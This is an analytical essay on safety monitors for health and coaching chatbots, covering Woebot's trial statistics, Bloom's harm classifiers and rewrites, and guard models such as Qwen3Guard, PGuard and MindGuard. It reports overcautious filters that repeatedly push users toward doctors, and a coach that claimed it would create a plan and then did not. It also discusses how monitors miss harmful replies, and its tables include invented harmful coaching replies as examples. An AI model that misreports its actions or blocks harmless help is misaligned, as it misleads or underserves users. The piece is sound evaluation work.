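Even this limit is too favourable, because it treats the replies as independent. They came from at most 81 people, and a user with an unusual problem, or one who writes in Spanish, can set off the same fault several times. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of replies by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the average number of replies per user, about 27, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes of one user's replies are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different users) to 1 (always the same). The result is the number of independent replies that would carry as much information. A sample without failures gives no estimate of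 ρ, so the table shows a range:

| ρ | Equivalent independent replies | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,207 | 0.14% |
| 0.05 | 955 | 0.31% |
| 0.2 | 353 | 0.85% |
| 1 | 81 | 3.7% |

The last row also shows how many users got at least one bad reply in two weeks, which may matter more to an operator. None of the 81 did, but the true share could be as high as 3.7%, or about one user in 27. Neither figure covers people who reported being at acute risk of suicide, because the trial excluded them.

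A clean record of this size can't rule out a failure rate like Tessa's, which Cass counted as 0.1%. A chatbot that failed at that rate would produce about two bad replies in 2,207. Even if its failures were independent, it would have about an 11% chance of getting through a trial like Woebot's without any.

### Whether the checks caught anything

Campellone and colleagues describe their result as "100% true negatives". A true negative is a good reply that the monitor passes. If all 2,207 replies were true negatives, the sample contained no bad replies, so the review can't be used to estimate recall, the share of bad replies that the output checks catch.

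Campellone and colleagues do not report how many drafts the filter or the banned-word list stopped, so readers cannot tell how much these output checks contributed to the clean result. The model may have written nothing bad, because the script gave it small, easy tasks and the prompt rules were enough. In that case, removing the checks would not have changed the result, and the trial gives no evidence of how they would perform around a chatbot with a looser script. If the model instead wrote dozens of bad drafts and the checks stopped them all before a user saw them, the result would be good evidence for the checks. The counts are also missing for the earlier test with 42 invented users.

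A count of the stopped drafts, with a label for each, would have partly answered the question. A more direct test is to give the output checks known bad drafts, such as ones containing a diagnosis or a dose of medication, and count how many they stop. Campellone and colleagues suggest a future "dismantling study" to measure what each layer contributes. Testers could switch off one layer at a time and see whether failures appear, presumably with invented users rather than patients.

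The two checks on the user's message raise the opposite question of how often they flagged messages that were fine. Some counts are available for the concerning-language classifier, which flagged nothing from 61 of the 81 users in the generative group and at least one message from each of the other 20. The paper's table lists 15 users with one flag and 2 with two, but gives the latter as 6% of the group. Five users with two flags would match both the percentage and the total, and would bring the number of flags to 25. That is about 0.1% of the roughly 21,600 exchanges, although the rate per typed message would be higher if users often tapped a button instead of typing.

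Some of these flags were probably false alarms, since the trial had screened out people with a suicidal plan or a recent attempt. Others may have come from people who got worse or had not been open at screening. Campellone and colleagues do not report how many flags were correct. False alarms do users little harm, because Woebot only offers a list of helplines. Missing a real risk could be far more harmful, and nobody reports having searched the unflagged messages for missed cases.

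The paper gives no counts for the off-topic classifier. The reviewers read what Woebot wrote and did not record how many good messages the classifier had rejected. The paper's only supplement is a standard checklist for reporting trials. Woebot Health has written that it monitors the accuracy, precision and recall of the classifiers in its scripted chatbot, so it may have had such figures for this one too.

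This kind of false alarm can harm someone using a mood coach. If Woebot asks about a negative thought and the user writes that her father died on Sunday, a classifier trained to look for an answer to the question might label her message off topic, and Woebot would ask her for the thought again. Satisfaction was almost the same in both groups, at 23.5 with generated text and 24 without it on a scale from 8 to 32. Woebot is therefore unlikely to have rejected good messages constantly, but an average over two weeks would barely change because of a few bad moments. To measure how often these false alarms happened, someone would have to read the messages the classifier rejected and count how many deserved an answer.

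## Bloom: an exercise coach that rewrites its flagged replies

*Bloom* (Jörke, Genç and colleagues, 2026) describes an iPhone app that researchers at Stanford University built for people who want to exercise more. Its chatbot, Beebo, ran on the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken. The researchers built checks for the faults most specific to a coach, such as encouraging someone to run on an injury. Woebot's output checks had no step for these faults. When a check flags one of Beebo's drafts, the software has the model rewrite it and sends the new version, without showing the user a refusal or a notice.

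### Keeping the coach to its programme

Beebo follows Active Choices, a counselling programme from Stanford's medical school that coaches usually deliver by telephone. The coach holds a first conversation with the client, then checks in regularly to review and set weekly goals. The team took two sets of prompts for this from its earlier chatbot, *GPTCoach* (Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), which it designed after interviewing 12 health professionals and 10 people who might want coaching.

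One set divides a scheduled conversation into stages, such as goal setting, and keeps the model on the topic of the current stage. The other set guides how the model talks to the user. Before each reply, the model predicts which strategy from motivational interviewing fits best, then writes a reply that uses it. Motivational interviewing is a counselling method in which the coach draws out the client's own reasons for change instead of prescribing what to do. In a Stanford University article (2026), Jörke explains this choice by saying that commercial apps often prescribe a workout plan and expect the user to follow it, while the health coaches he interviewed found a non-prescriptive style more effective, especially with beginners.

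These prompts guide the model as it writes, but no monitor then checks whether the reply stayed on topic or used the chosen strategy. The team enforced one rule in software. Beebo cannot leave the goal-setting stage until it has called the function that creates the weekly plan, because it sometimes said it would create a plan and then didn't. Such a rule is reliable because the software only has to check whether something has happened.

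Without the topic prompts, Beebo adapted to the conversation more naturally but veered off course and lost track of the goals. The prompts sometimes made it feel rigid, and many users slid into one-word answers as the questions became repetitive. Beebo runs without the prompts in chats that users start themselves between check-ins, so drift is probably most likely there, though the paper gives no figures on drift.

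There is somewhat more evidence on manner. Trained experts coded every transcript from GPTCoach's laboratory study for adherence to motivational interviewing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from that project that chained prompts were enough, without further training of the model. The closest evidence for Bloom comes from a survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, users' agreement with the statement "I received unsolicited advice" averaged 1.42 after the first session and 1.96 after four weeks. In the comparison group, whose app had no chatbot, it fell from 2.18 to 1.86. The team ran no significance tests on its surveys, and only 26 people had the chatbot, so the rise may be chance. A monitor for the rule about asking before giving advice could have shown whether Beebo broke it more often over time.

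### Five kinds of harm

The team drafted a list of harms from earlier research, then discussed it with four people: a doctoral candidate in clinical psychology, a project manager who had tested mental-health chatbots for weaknesses, a former health coach, and a lab manager who had trained coaches for clinical trials. The four described real situations in which clients were at risk and how a chatbot should respond. They wanted it to set clear boundaries, show empathy without acting as a clinician, and refer people to professionals when appropriate. Going by their roles, none of the four was a doctor or physiotherapist, although the first category on the final list covers pain and injury. Active Choices does supply safety advice from the American College of Sports Medicine.

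The last column of this table gives invented examples.

| Category | What the coach should do | A reply that breaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily harm or overexertion | Recognise the risk, advise stopping if need be, and point to a medical professional | A user's shin hurts more after every run. The coach suggests a softer path and keeps all four runs. |
| Body image and eating disorders | Avoid reinforcing harmful behaviour, keep the focus on activity, and point to professional help when needed | A user plans to skip dinner on rest days to get a flat stomach by June. The coach praises her discipline. |
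| Mental health | Keep boundaries, respond supportively, and point to professional help when needed | A user has felt nothing for weeks and sees no point in getting up. The coach promises that a brisk walk will fix it. |
| Negative mindsets and feedback | Avoid endorsing guilt or low self-worth as a motive | A user calls herself lazy for missing two walks. The coach agrees and tells her to use that feeling tomorrow. |
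| Inaccurate or out-of-scope advice | Stay within its competence, and answer correctly inside it | A user asks whether his blood-pressure tablets are making him tired. The coach tells him to halve the dose on training days. |

A general harm filter would flag few of these replies. The fourth category is closer to a coaching guideline than to harm in the usual sense. The fifth covers whether a reply is true, which Woebot's reviewers did not check. It would still miss some off-topic replies, such as a competent paragraph for a job application, which is neither inaccurate nor beyond what the model can do.

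Each category has its own classifier, which is a prompt to the language model. The prompts are "few-shot", meaning they include examples with the right answers. A classifier returns a verdict, harmful or not, and a reason. For the user with the sore shin, the first classifier might label the draft harmful because it ignores worsening pain. If any of the five returns "harmful", the model receives a revision prompt containing the draft, the conversation so far and the reasons, which show what to change. It then writes a safer version.

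### How well the classifiers scored

Jörke and colleagues built a benchmark of 600 examples, each with a user's message, a reply and a label. Half of the replies in each category are harmful. The team wrote the 100 training examples and used them in the classifiers' prompts. For the 400 validation examples, a language model generated candidates, and the team picked 80 per category and rewrote most of them to be more realistic or harder to classify. The team then tuned the prompts on this set, so the scores on it are inflated. Ten researchers outside the team wrote the 100 test examples, ten each. The team later decided that seven of these were mislabeled, and reports the test results both ways.

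Each cell gives precision, then recall, averaged over ten runs:

| | Validation (400) | Test (100) | Test, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily harm | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.91 |
| Body image | 1.00 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Mental health | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.86 |
| Negative mindsets | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Inaccurate advice | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
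| Overall, strict | 0.88 / 0.96 | 0.78 / 0.96 | 0.89 / 0.95 |
| Overall, relaxed | 0.88 / 0.98 | 0.78 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.97 |

Overall accuracy under relaxed scoring was 93% on the validation set, 85% on the original test set and 92% after the corrections.

Strict and relaxed scoring differ when only the wrong classifier flags a harmful reply. If the mental-health classifier flags the praise for skipping dinner but the body-image classifier does not, strict scoring counts a miss and relaxed scoring counts a catch. Relaxed scoring matches the app, where any flag leads to a rewrite. The strict score still matters because a flag from the wrong classifier may give the revision prompt a reason that misses the real problem. The two scores are close, so such mismatches were rare.

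The table also shows that each classifier flags almost no safe replies from its own category in the validation set, yet overall precision is only 0.88. This is because the category rows test each classifier only on examples from its own category, while in the overall rows any of the five can flag any reply. The averages imply that the classifiers flagged about 25 of the 200 safe validation replies, and that only about two of those flags came from the classifier for the reply's own category. The rest came from classifiers checking replies outside their category, at a rate of roughly 3% per check. That rate is low, but the false alarms add up because all five classifiers check every reply. An operator who adds a sixth category should therefore expect more false alarms, even if the new classifier does well on its own examples.

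The body-image classifier, whose category includes advice like Tessa's, missed about five of the 40 harmful validation replies in that category, more than the other four classifiers combined missed in theirs. It missed almost none of the test examples, but there were only about ten.

The classifiers' results also vary from run to run, even though the team set the model's temperature to 0 to make its output as repeatable as possible. The recall of the bodily-harm classifier changed between runs, so Bloom could rewrite a harmful reply on one occasion and send the same reply unchanged on another.

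### Seven wrong labels

On the original test set, the classifiers caught about 48 of 50 harmful replies and flagged 13 or 14 of the 50 safe ones, for a precision of 0.78. The authors then reviewed the examples and judged that seven replies the outside researchers had labelled safe were harmful. They attribute the original labels to misunderstandings of difficult edge cases. With these seven relabelled as harmful, the set had 57 harmful and 43 safe replies. The classifiers caught about 55 of the 57 and flagged about 6 of the 43, which raised precision to 0.90.

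This did not require any change in the classifiers' verdicts. The averages imply that at least one classifier had already flagged each of the seven replies, so each correction turned a false positive into a true positive. The category scores also imply that four of the seven were about mental health. The outside researchers had written ten safe replies in that category, so the authors disagreed with them on four of the ten. That looks more like a difference between informed people over what counts as safe than like carelessness, and a classifier that follows the authors' written criteria will naturally agree with the authors.

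The paper does not explain how they found the seven. If they reread only the replies where label and classifier disagreed, they would have missed any harmful reply that both had marked safe, and it would still be scored as a correct classification. The safer method is to have people who cannot see the verdicts relabel all 100.

Wrong labels distort precision in a way that is easy to calculate. Let P be the true precision, a the share of rightly flagged replies that labellers call safe, and c the share of wrongly flagged replies that they call harmful. Then

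measured precision = P(1 − a) + (1 − P)c

For Bloom's test, P is 0.90, a is 7/55 and c is 0. The formula gives 0.79, which matches the reported 0.78 up to rounding. Calling harmful replies safe matters more when most flags are correct, as they are here, but calling safe replies harmful matters more in a live service, where most flags are false alarms.

### The same classifiers in a live service

If these classifiers checked the walking coach's 20,000 replies a month, of which 1% are harmful, they would catch 194 of the 200 harmful replies at the rates from the corrected test set. They would also flag 6 in 43 of the 19,800 safe replies, or about 2,760. By the base-rate formula, precision would fall from 90% to 6–7%, so about one rewrite in fifteen would repair a harmful reply. With the original labels, precision would be 3.5%.

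Labelling false alarms as harmful now distorts the measured precision more than labelling harmful replies as safe. If labellers called an eighth of the rightly flagged replies safe, as they did on the test set, the measured precision would fall by less than one percentage point. If they called just 5% of the false alarms harmful, it would rise from 6.6% to about 11%.

The false-alarm rate in real use may well be lower than on the benchmark. The researchers deliberately made many of the safe validation examples difficult, and the test set has its own edge cases. Every safe example also belongs to one of the five harm categories, whereas much of a coach's work is tasks such as moving a walk to Thursday or praising a finished one. If only one safe reply in five resembled the benchmark's safe examples and the classifiers never flagged the rest, the false-alarm rate would be 2.8% and precision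 26%.

The small test set adds uncertainty. Six false alarms among 43 safe replies are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 27%, and two misses among 57 harmful replies with a true rate between about 1% and 12%.

### What a rewrite costs

If the walking coach's operator blocked every flagged reply, then at the benchmark's false-positive rate about one good reply in seven would become a refusal, or nearly three in a conversation of twenty replies. Few people would keep using such a coach. With rewriting, the user still gets an answer when a harmless reply is flagged, though perhaps a slightly more careful one. This is why the Bloom team could aim to catch nearly all harmful replies "even at the cost of extra false positives".

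The drawbacks are smaller. Every reply needs five extra verdicts from a language model before it goes out, and a flagged reply also needs a revision. The paper doesn't report how much time or money this adds.

Rewrites can also make a coach tiresome. One participant complained that Beebo recommended a doctor every time they mentioned not feeling well, and added, "Okay yeah, I know." Jörke and colleagues attribute this to overly cautious filters. People with injuries or mobility problems probably get such rewrites repeatedly, because they often mention pain, and they usually have a doctor already. The study included one participant with foot and mobility problems and another in rehabilitation after a car accident, and both praised Beebo's tailored support. Another participant found Beebo "overprotective" and felt that it was talking them out of exercising. The paper does not link that complaint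 to the filters, and Beebo's gentle coaching style could equally explain it.

A rewrite may also break a rule that the draft had kept. If the draft asks an open question about a sore knee and the revision prompt tells the model to make the reply safe, the model may well replace the question with a list of precautions. The new reply would be harmless, but it would give advice before asking. The paper describes no further check after the revision, so a false statement introduced in the rewrite would also reach the user.

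Beebo creates weekly plans and, in chats that users start, can add or delete workouts. The filters judge its messages, so if Beebo has already added a hard run for someone with a sore shin, a gentler message does not remove the run from the plan. An operator who copies this design should also check the plan, or hold back any change until the reply has passed.

Rewriting also hides problems in the original drafts from the operator, unless the operator keeps the drafts and reads them. By contrast, users may complain when a reply is blocked, and the operator learns from replies sent to a person for review. If a user writes that he wants to die, a better-worded reply may not be enough, and the service may need to bring in a person.

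### The classifiers grade the rewrites

To test the revision prompt, the team ran all the harmful replies through it ten times and rechecked the results with the five classifiers. The classifiers still flagged 1.15% of the rewrites on the validation set and 0.18% (one of 570) on the corrected test set.

These figures show that the rewrites pass the classifiers, not that they are safe. The revision prompt uses the same list of harms as the classifiers, and in the app it is also given their reasons, which helps it produce text that passes. Any kind of bad advice that the classifiers miss in a draft, they will also miss in a rewrite. The two or so harmful test replies that they initially missed would count as repaired even if the revision step had returned them unchanged.

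The test also sent every harmful reply to the revision prompt, whereas the app sends only flagged ones. The classifiers missed about 3% of the harmful test replies, which would have reached users unchanged. At that rate, the walking coach would send six harmful replies a month, while failed rewrites, at the reported rate, would add about one every three months. The classifiers' misses are by far the larger problem, unless many rewrites are harmful in ways the classifiers cannot detect.

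People who had not seen the verdicts could have checked this by reading a sample of the rewrites. A clinician could read fifty-seven replies in an afternoon. They could also have read rewrites of safe replies, which the team did not test. Rewrites of safe replies would be the majority in a live service, so the claim that a false alarm does little harm under this design is still supported only by reasoning and a few interviews.

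### Four weeks with 26 users

The team tested Bloom in May and June 2025 with 54 adults: 26 used the chatbot and 28 used the version without a language model. Across both groups, the share of people who got the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week rose from 36% to 72%. The chatbot did not clearly increase activity more than the other version, although its users reported larger improvements in how they felt about exercise.

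The study does not show how well the monitor worked. Jörke and colleagues do not report how often the filters flagged a reply, how many flags were correct, or which categories they came from. They analysed interviews, surveys, data from participants' watches and records of app use, but they do not report reviewing the replies themselves, whereas Woebot's team read every generated reply that users received. The complaint about doctors is almost the only evidence of what Bloom's filters did.

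There could have been anywhere from a handful to hundreds of rewrites. If each of the 26 users received 100 replies, the filters checked 2,600. At the benchmark's false-alarm rate, they would have rewritten about 360 good replies, or about 70 at the lower rate of 2.8%. If 1% of the drafts were harmful, the classifiers probably missed at most one of those 26. Comparing the flagged drafts with their rewrites would have shown what Beebo got wrong on its own and how much good coaching the revision prompt made worse.

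## Qwen3Guard, PGuard and MindGuard: checking for harm, even while a reply is being written

Bloom's classifiers are prompts to a large general model, and every reply has to wait for five verdicts. An operator can instead use a guard model already trained to recognise harm. Some guard models judge the finished reply, while others check it as the chatbot writes.

### From labelled examples to a verdict

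Developers of a guard model start with a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm it should flag. They collect prompts and replies, label each one, and adjust a language model until it produces the right label for most of them. One training example might contain the walker's question about her tight chest, the advice to hold her pace, and the label "unsafe".

Meta's Llama Guard (2023) set the pattern of having a language model read moderation instructions and a message, then write its verdict in a fixed format. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, reports that the first version of Llama Guard was trained on 13,997 samples.

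A monitor's taxonomy limits which coaching faults it can flag. *PGuard*, from a team at Alibaba, uses 29 categories, compared with five in Bielik Guard. One covers unqualified medical advice that could endanger health, and another includes encouraging reckless behaviour. The advice to add a second hill could fall under either. The paper does not report separate results for these categories on replies, so it is unclear how often PGuard would catch such advice.

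Alibaba's Qwen group also develops Qwen3Guard. According to the model card, the group trained it on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. It comes in three sizes, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and in two versions. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a whole text and writes a verdict, while Qwen3Guard-Stream gives a verdict at each token.

Qwen3Guard-Gen writes a verdict that gives a severity (safe, controversial or unsafe) and any harm categories. For a reply, the verdict also states whether the chatbot refused the request. The operator's software has to extract these details from the text. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *qwen3 guard* describes a program that fails closed if it finds no severity, as Reddy and Reddy's design does when it can't read a verdict.

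The operator also has to decide whether to count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) tests both modes and gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number out of 100. On seven sets of English prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard-Gen averaged 86.2 in strict mode. The report gives an average of 90.0 because it uses whichever mode scored higher on each set. An operator has to choose a mode before knowing which will do better, so 90.0 overstates the performance to expect.

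The operator's software can get finer control than two modes allow by reading the probability of a label instead of the label itself. Before a guard model writes its label, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.3, the model will probably write "safe", but software with a threshold of 0.25 will still flag the message. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compare guard models at the same recall.

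### How a streaming monitor scores a reply

Qwen3Guard-Stream has a classification head, a small component that turns the model's internal numbers into a verdict at each token. Qwen3Guard-Stream is still a separate language model that has to process the whole conversation alongside the chatbot. PGuard needs no second language model because it uses numbers that the chatbot's own model already computes. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. PGuard uses the lists from three of these layers.

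Suppose the walking coach runs PGuard and the woman asks about her tight chest:

1. The chatbot's model processes her message. PGuard scores the message before the reply begins, so the software can step in at this point.
2. The model produces a token of the reply. PGuard combines the lists from the three layers, giving more weight to the layers that are most informative for that token.
3. PGuard updates a running summary of the reply.
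4. At every tenth token, a classifier uses the summary to estimate a probability for each category of harm.
5. If a probability reaches the threshold for its category, the software can log the reply, stop it or steer the model towards a safer continuation. PGuard supplies only the scores, and the operator chooses the action.

The operator can set a different interval in step 4. With an interval of ten, the next score comes at most nine tokens after any new token.

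One version of PGuard keeps its running summary as moving averages:

m(t) = α h(t) + (1 − α) m(t − 1), where α = 1 − e^(−1/λ)

h(t) is the list of numbers at token t, m(t) is the average after that token, and λ sets how quickly older tokens lose weight. After ten more tokens, a token's weight falls to 37% of its initial value if λ = 10, but only to 90% if λ = 100. PGuard keeps several averages with different values of λ, so it can respond both to a sudden dangerous phrase and to a risk that builds up over a paragraph.

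Another version uses a recurrent unit, a small network that learns how much of the old summary to keep at each token. A third version, called stateless, keeps no summary. It judges each token from its current lists, which already reflect the earlier text.

Keeping a summary improves detection in replies. With the same chatbot model, the average F1 on replies was 79.5 for the stateless version, 83.3 with moving averages and 86.0 with the recurrent unit. The scores also fluctuate less. Among the texts that the moving-average versions flagged in one test set, about 93% had at least 50 consecutive tokens with a risk score above 0.5, compared with 60–69% for the stateless versions. An operator could wait for several high scores in a row before stopping a reply. This should prevent some false alarms and add a short delay, though the paper does not test it.

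The recurrent unit's summary starts from the user's message. This helps when whether a reply is dangerous depends on the question. For example, advice to hold your pace is fine for most walkers but not for someone with a tight chest. It could also cause false alarms when a user asks something alarming and the chatbot answers carefully.

Of the unsafe replies PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text and 92.3% within the first fifth. These figures come from general safety tests, where the harm may begin in the first sentence. A coaching chatbot might open with sympathy and make a harmful suggestion only at the end, and a monitor that needs evidence of harm cannot flag that reply early.

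Stopping a reply halfway can itself cause harm if the user has already seen the beginning. For example, if the coach writes "You can do the second hill" and the monitor stops it before "once a doctor has checked your chest", the user sees only the dangerous half of the sentence. SentGuard, the monitor by Yu and colleagues, avoids this by showing each sentence only after clearing it, although a condition in the next sentence could still get lost.

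In the paper's tests, PGuard slowed the chatbot model's text generation by less than 3%, whereas using a second large model to check replies can raise the cost of serving them to as much as 2.7 times the original. But PGuard needs access to the chatbot model's internal numbers, which a company that rents a model through an ordinary commercial interface usually can't see. The operator must also retrain PGuard after switching to a new model, even one from the same family.

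### More checks, more chances of a false alarm

A streaming monitor judges a reply many times as it is being written, and a single false alarm can be enough to stop a good reply. If PGuard scores a 300-token reply every ten tokens, it makes thirty judgements. With a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each, and independent errors, it would flag about 3% of good replies. The real rate is probably lower, because consecutive judgements cover almost the same text and tend to agree.

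Unfinished text is also harder to judge. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, give the example of a reply containing "how to overdose". A monitor that judges each token may block the reply at "overdose", before later words show that it is about prevention.

Besides false alarms, Yu and colleagues measure detection within k sentences, the share of unsafe replies that a monitor flags by the end of sentence k. The table averages their results over five test sets:

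| Monitor | Unsafe replies flagged within two sentences | Safe replies flagged at any prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.7% | 22.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 58.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% |

Qwen3Guard-Gen is meant for whole texts and raises many false alarms on partial ones. On StreamSafe, Yu and colleagues' test set, it flagged 45% of safe replies at some prefix. On full replies from the same set, Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 95.3. If half the replies were safe, that score would require a false-alarm rate of at most about 10%, so most of the false alarms seem to come from judging unfinished text. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which its developers built to judge unfinished text, flagged 12.6% of safe replies.

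SentGuard has an advantage on StreamSafe because its training examples come from the same collection. On WildGuardTest, an outside dataset, it still flagged 88.7% of unsafe replies within two sentences, compared with 52.8% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, and their false-alarm rates were similar (4.5% and 4.0%).

Detection within k sentences has a weakness as a measure for coaching, because it counts from the start of the reply. If the harm begins in the fifth sentence, a monitor that correctly flags it there gets no credit for detection within two sentences. It would be fairer to count from the sentence where the harm begins, as Kavumba and colleagues do.

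Checking a flagged reply again before stopping it can reduce false alarms. In FreoStream, a second step predicts how the reply will continue and uses that prediction to judge it again. The software stops the reply only if both verdicts are "unsafe". Wang, Shen and colleagues tested this with the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream on four sets of harmless questions that look dangerous. FreoStream cut the average share of unnecessary refusals from 28.4% to 7.2%, but with the second step removed, the share was 28.7%. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream unnecessarily refused 11.4% on its own, so a larger monitor brings much of the same benefit.

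In a similar arrangement, a separate guard model called YuFeng-XGuard reviews whatever PGuard flags. On replies to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, this raised precision from 95% to 100%, while recall stayed at 86.36%. These percentages are consistent with a test containing only 22 unsafe replies, of which PGuard caught 19. If so, the second check improved precision by removing a single false alarm. A much larger test on ordinary replies is more convincing. The share blocked fell from 0.215% to 0.056%, which is 16 of roughly 28,600 replies. In either design, the second check cannot catch an unsafe reply that the first one missed.

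### Harmless replies that PGuard flags

To estimate false alarms on ordinary conversation, the PGuard team ran several monitors on two collections that they call real-world benign text. Alpaca consists mostly of short instructions and answers that researchers generated with a language model. WildChat contains logs of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The last column of the table applies the average rate to a 20-reply conversation, assuming independent errors:

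| Monitor | Alpaca replies flagged | WildChat replies flagged | Average | 20-reply conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard, six versions | 0.14–0.24% | 4.43–5.44% | 2.32–2.80% | 37–43% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 0.46% | 3.94% | 2.20% | 36% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 0.12% | 1.94% | 1.03% | 19% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.35% | 1.43% | 0.89% | 16% |

Most coaches would find an interruption in around 40% of conversations unacceptable. But that figure is based on an average that gives both collections equal weight, and a real service may have a different mix. PGuard would interrupt only 3–5% of 20-reply conversations at the Alpaca rates, but 60–67% at the WildChat rates.

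The WildChat figure may also include correct flags, because the paper describes no step to confirm that the text was benign. Wu and colleagues also used WildChat for a test, but kept only prompts that its creators had labelled safe, which implies that the collection contains others. If 3% of the WildChat replies were really unsafe and PGuard caught 85% of them, about 2.6 of the 4.4 to 5.4 flags per hundred replies would be correct, and the true false-alarm rate would be only 2–3%. Someone could settle this by reading a sample of the flagged replies, much as Wróbel and colleagues labelled the prompts their models flagged.

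The false-alarm rate for a coach depends on what its users talk about. Messages about shoes and lunchtime walks are probably closer to Alpaca. A mood coach has more conversations that sound dangerous but are not, and PGuard does less well on these. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions that look harmful, PGuard's versions flagged 6.5–12.3% of the replies, while Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 0.13%. However, FreoStream reports 22.7% for the same size of Qwen3Guard-Stream on a harder part of OR-Bench, with GPT-5 deciding which replies were unnecessary refusals. The same monitor's false-alarm rate can therefore vary widely with the questions and the way of counting.

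PGuard's thresholds differ by category, so an operator could raise only those that cause trouble. Copying a threshold from another version would be a mistake, because thresholds also vary with the version and the chatbot's model. For unqualified medical advice in a text reply, they range from 46% to 95%. The developers set each one on separate validation data.

### A much higher false-alarm rate in TRACE

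Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models on 5,000 replies, 45% of them unsafe. The 8-billion-parameter version of YuFeng-XGuard had the best balance on final replies, missing 10.60% of the unsafe ones and flagging 14.76% of the safe ones. In the PGuard team's test on Alpaca and WildChat, the same model flagged an average of only 2.16%.

The sources of the replies probably explain much of this gap. More than half of the prompts in TRACE are unsafe, and many use tricks to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Two of the four models that answered them had been altered to suppress refusals. Some of the safe replies are therefore probably refusals or cautious answers to dangerous requests, which are harder to judge than a coaching chatbot's advice on lunchtime walks.

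The difference matters a great deal for the walking coach, which sends 20,000 replies a month, 200 of them bad. At the miss rate from TRACE, YuFeng-XGuard would catch about 179 of the bad replies. It would also flag about 2,920 good replies at the TRACE false-alarm rate, or about 430 at the other false-alarm rate. Precision would be 6% at the first rate and 29% at the second. Both calculations assume that the coach's bad replies are as easy to detect as those in TRACE, which is doubtful for harms such as advice to keep walking despite chest pain.

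The labels in TRACE are also uncertain. Three language models judged each reply, and the majority verdict became the label. Each model had to quote a passage to support its verdict, and people reviewed the label only when none of the majority's quotations matched the text. A quotation can match the text even when the verdict is wrong. If the three models are too cautious about the same topic, a guard model that correctly passes a reply on that topic is counted as having missed a problem. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may remain.

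Guard models also differ in which errors they tend to make. In TRACE, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 had far higher false-alarm rates than miss rates, while the reverse was true for Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard. An operator choosing between them needs both rates, because an F1 score alone may not show which error is more common.

### Why therapy talk sets off general monitors

MindGuard classifies only the user's messages, not the chatbot's replies. Farinhas and colleagues, most of them at the health company Sword Health, built it to detect when someone in a mental-health conversation may be in danger or may endanger others. It labels each new message "safe", "self-harm" or "harm to others", using the earlier conversation as context.

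General guard models often look for sensitive topics, which are common in therapy. A user may describe a suicide attempt from ten years ago, a friend's self-harm or a violent childhood, or say that he is drowning in work. None of these messages necessarily means that anyone is in danger now. Farinhas and colleagues also warn that guard models can miss an emerging crisis when a message contains no alarming words.

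To make a narrower monitor, they trained Qwen3Guard-Gen further on 5,812 user messages from invented therapy conversations. Language models played both patient and therapist in about 300 scenarios written with help from clinical experts. Another model labelled the messages, and those it marked safe included metaphors about death, accounts of past trauma, and passive suicidal thoughts (a wish to be dead without an intention to act) in people with strong protective factors, such as family support.

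For the test, ten psychologists played patients in 25-minute conversations with a chatbot, some low-risk and some high-risk. Three other psychologists then labelled 1,134 user messages from 67 of the conversations, seeing the chatbot's reply to each message only after they had rated it. By majority vote, they labelled 3.7% of the messages (about 42) unsafe. These came from 17 of the 67 conversations.

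All three labellers agreed on 94.4% of the messages, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.57. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, and it also works with more than two labellers:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The three psychologists who labelled the messages were not unanimous on 5.6% of them. If each of these was a two-to-one split, two of the three possible pairs disagreed on it, so the average disagreement between pairs was about 3.7%. An alpha of 0.57 means that they disagreed 57% less than expected by chance, which implies a chance disagreement of about 8.7% (1 − 3.7/8.7 ≈ 0.57).

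The labellers disagreed on about 63 messages, more than the 42 that the majority called unsafe. If they disagreed only over safe versus unsafe, all three must have called roughly 25 messages unsafe, and two of the three must have done so for the other 17. For another 45 or so, only one psychologist saw a danger. The test counts those messages as safe, so flagging one counts as a false alarm even though one psychologist also called it unsafe.

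Farinhas and colleagues compare false-alarm rates at two levels of recall, with all unsafe messages in one category:

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms at 90% recall | False alarms at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.740 | 71.3% | 79.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.795 | 82.2% | 93.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% |
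| MindGuard 4B | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |

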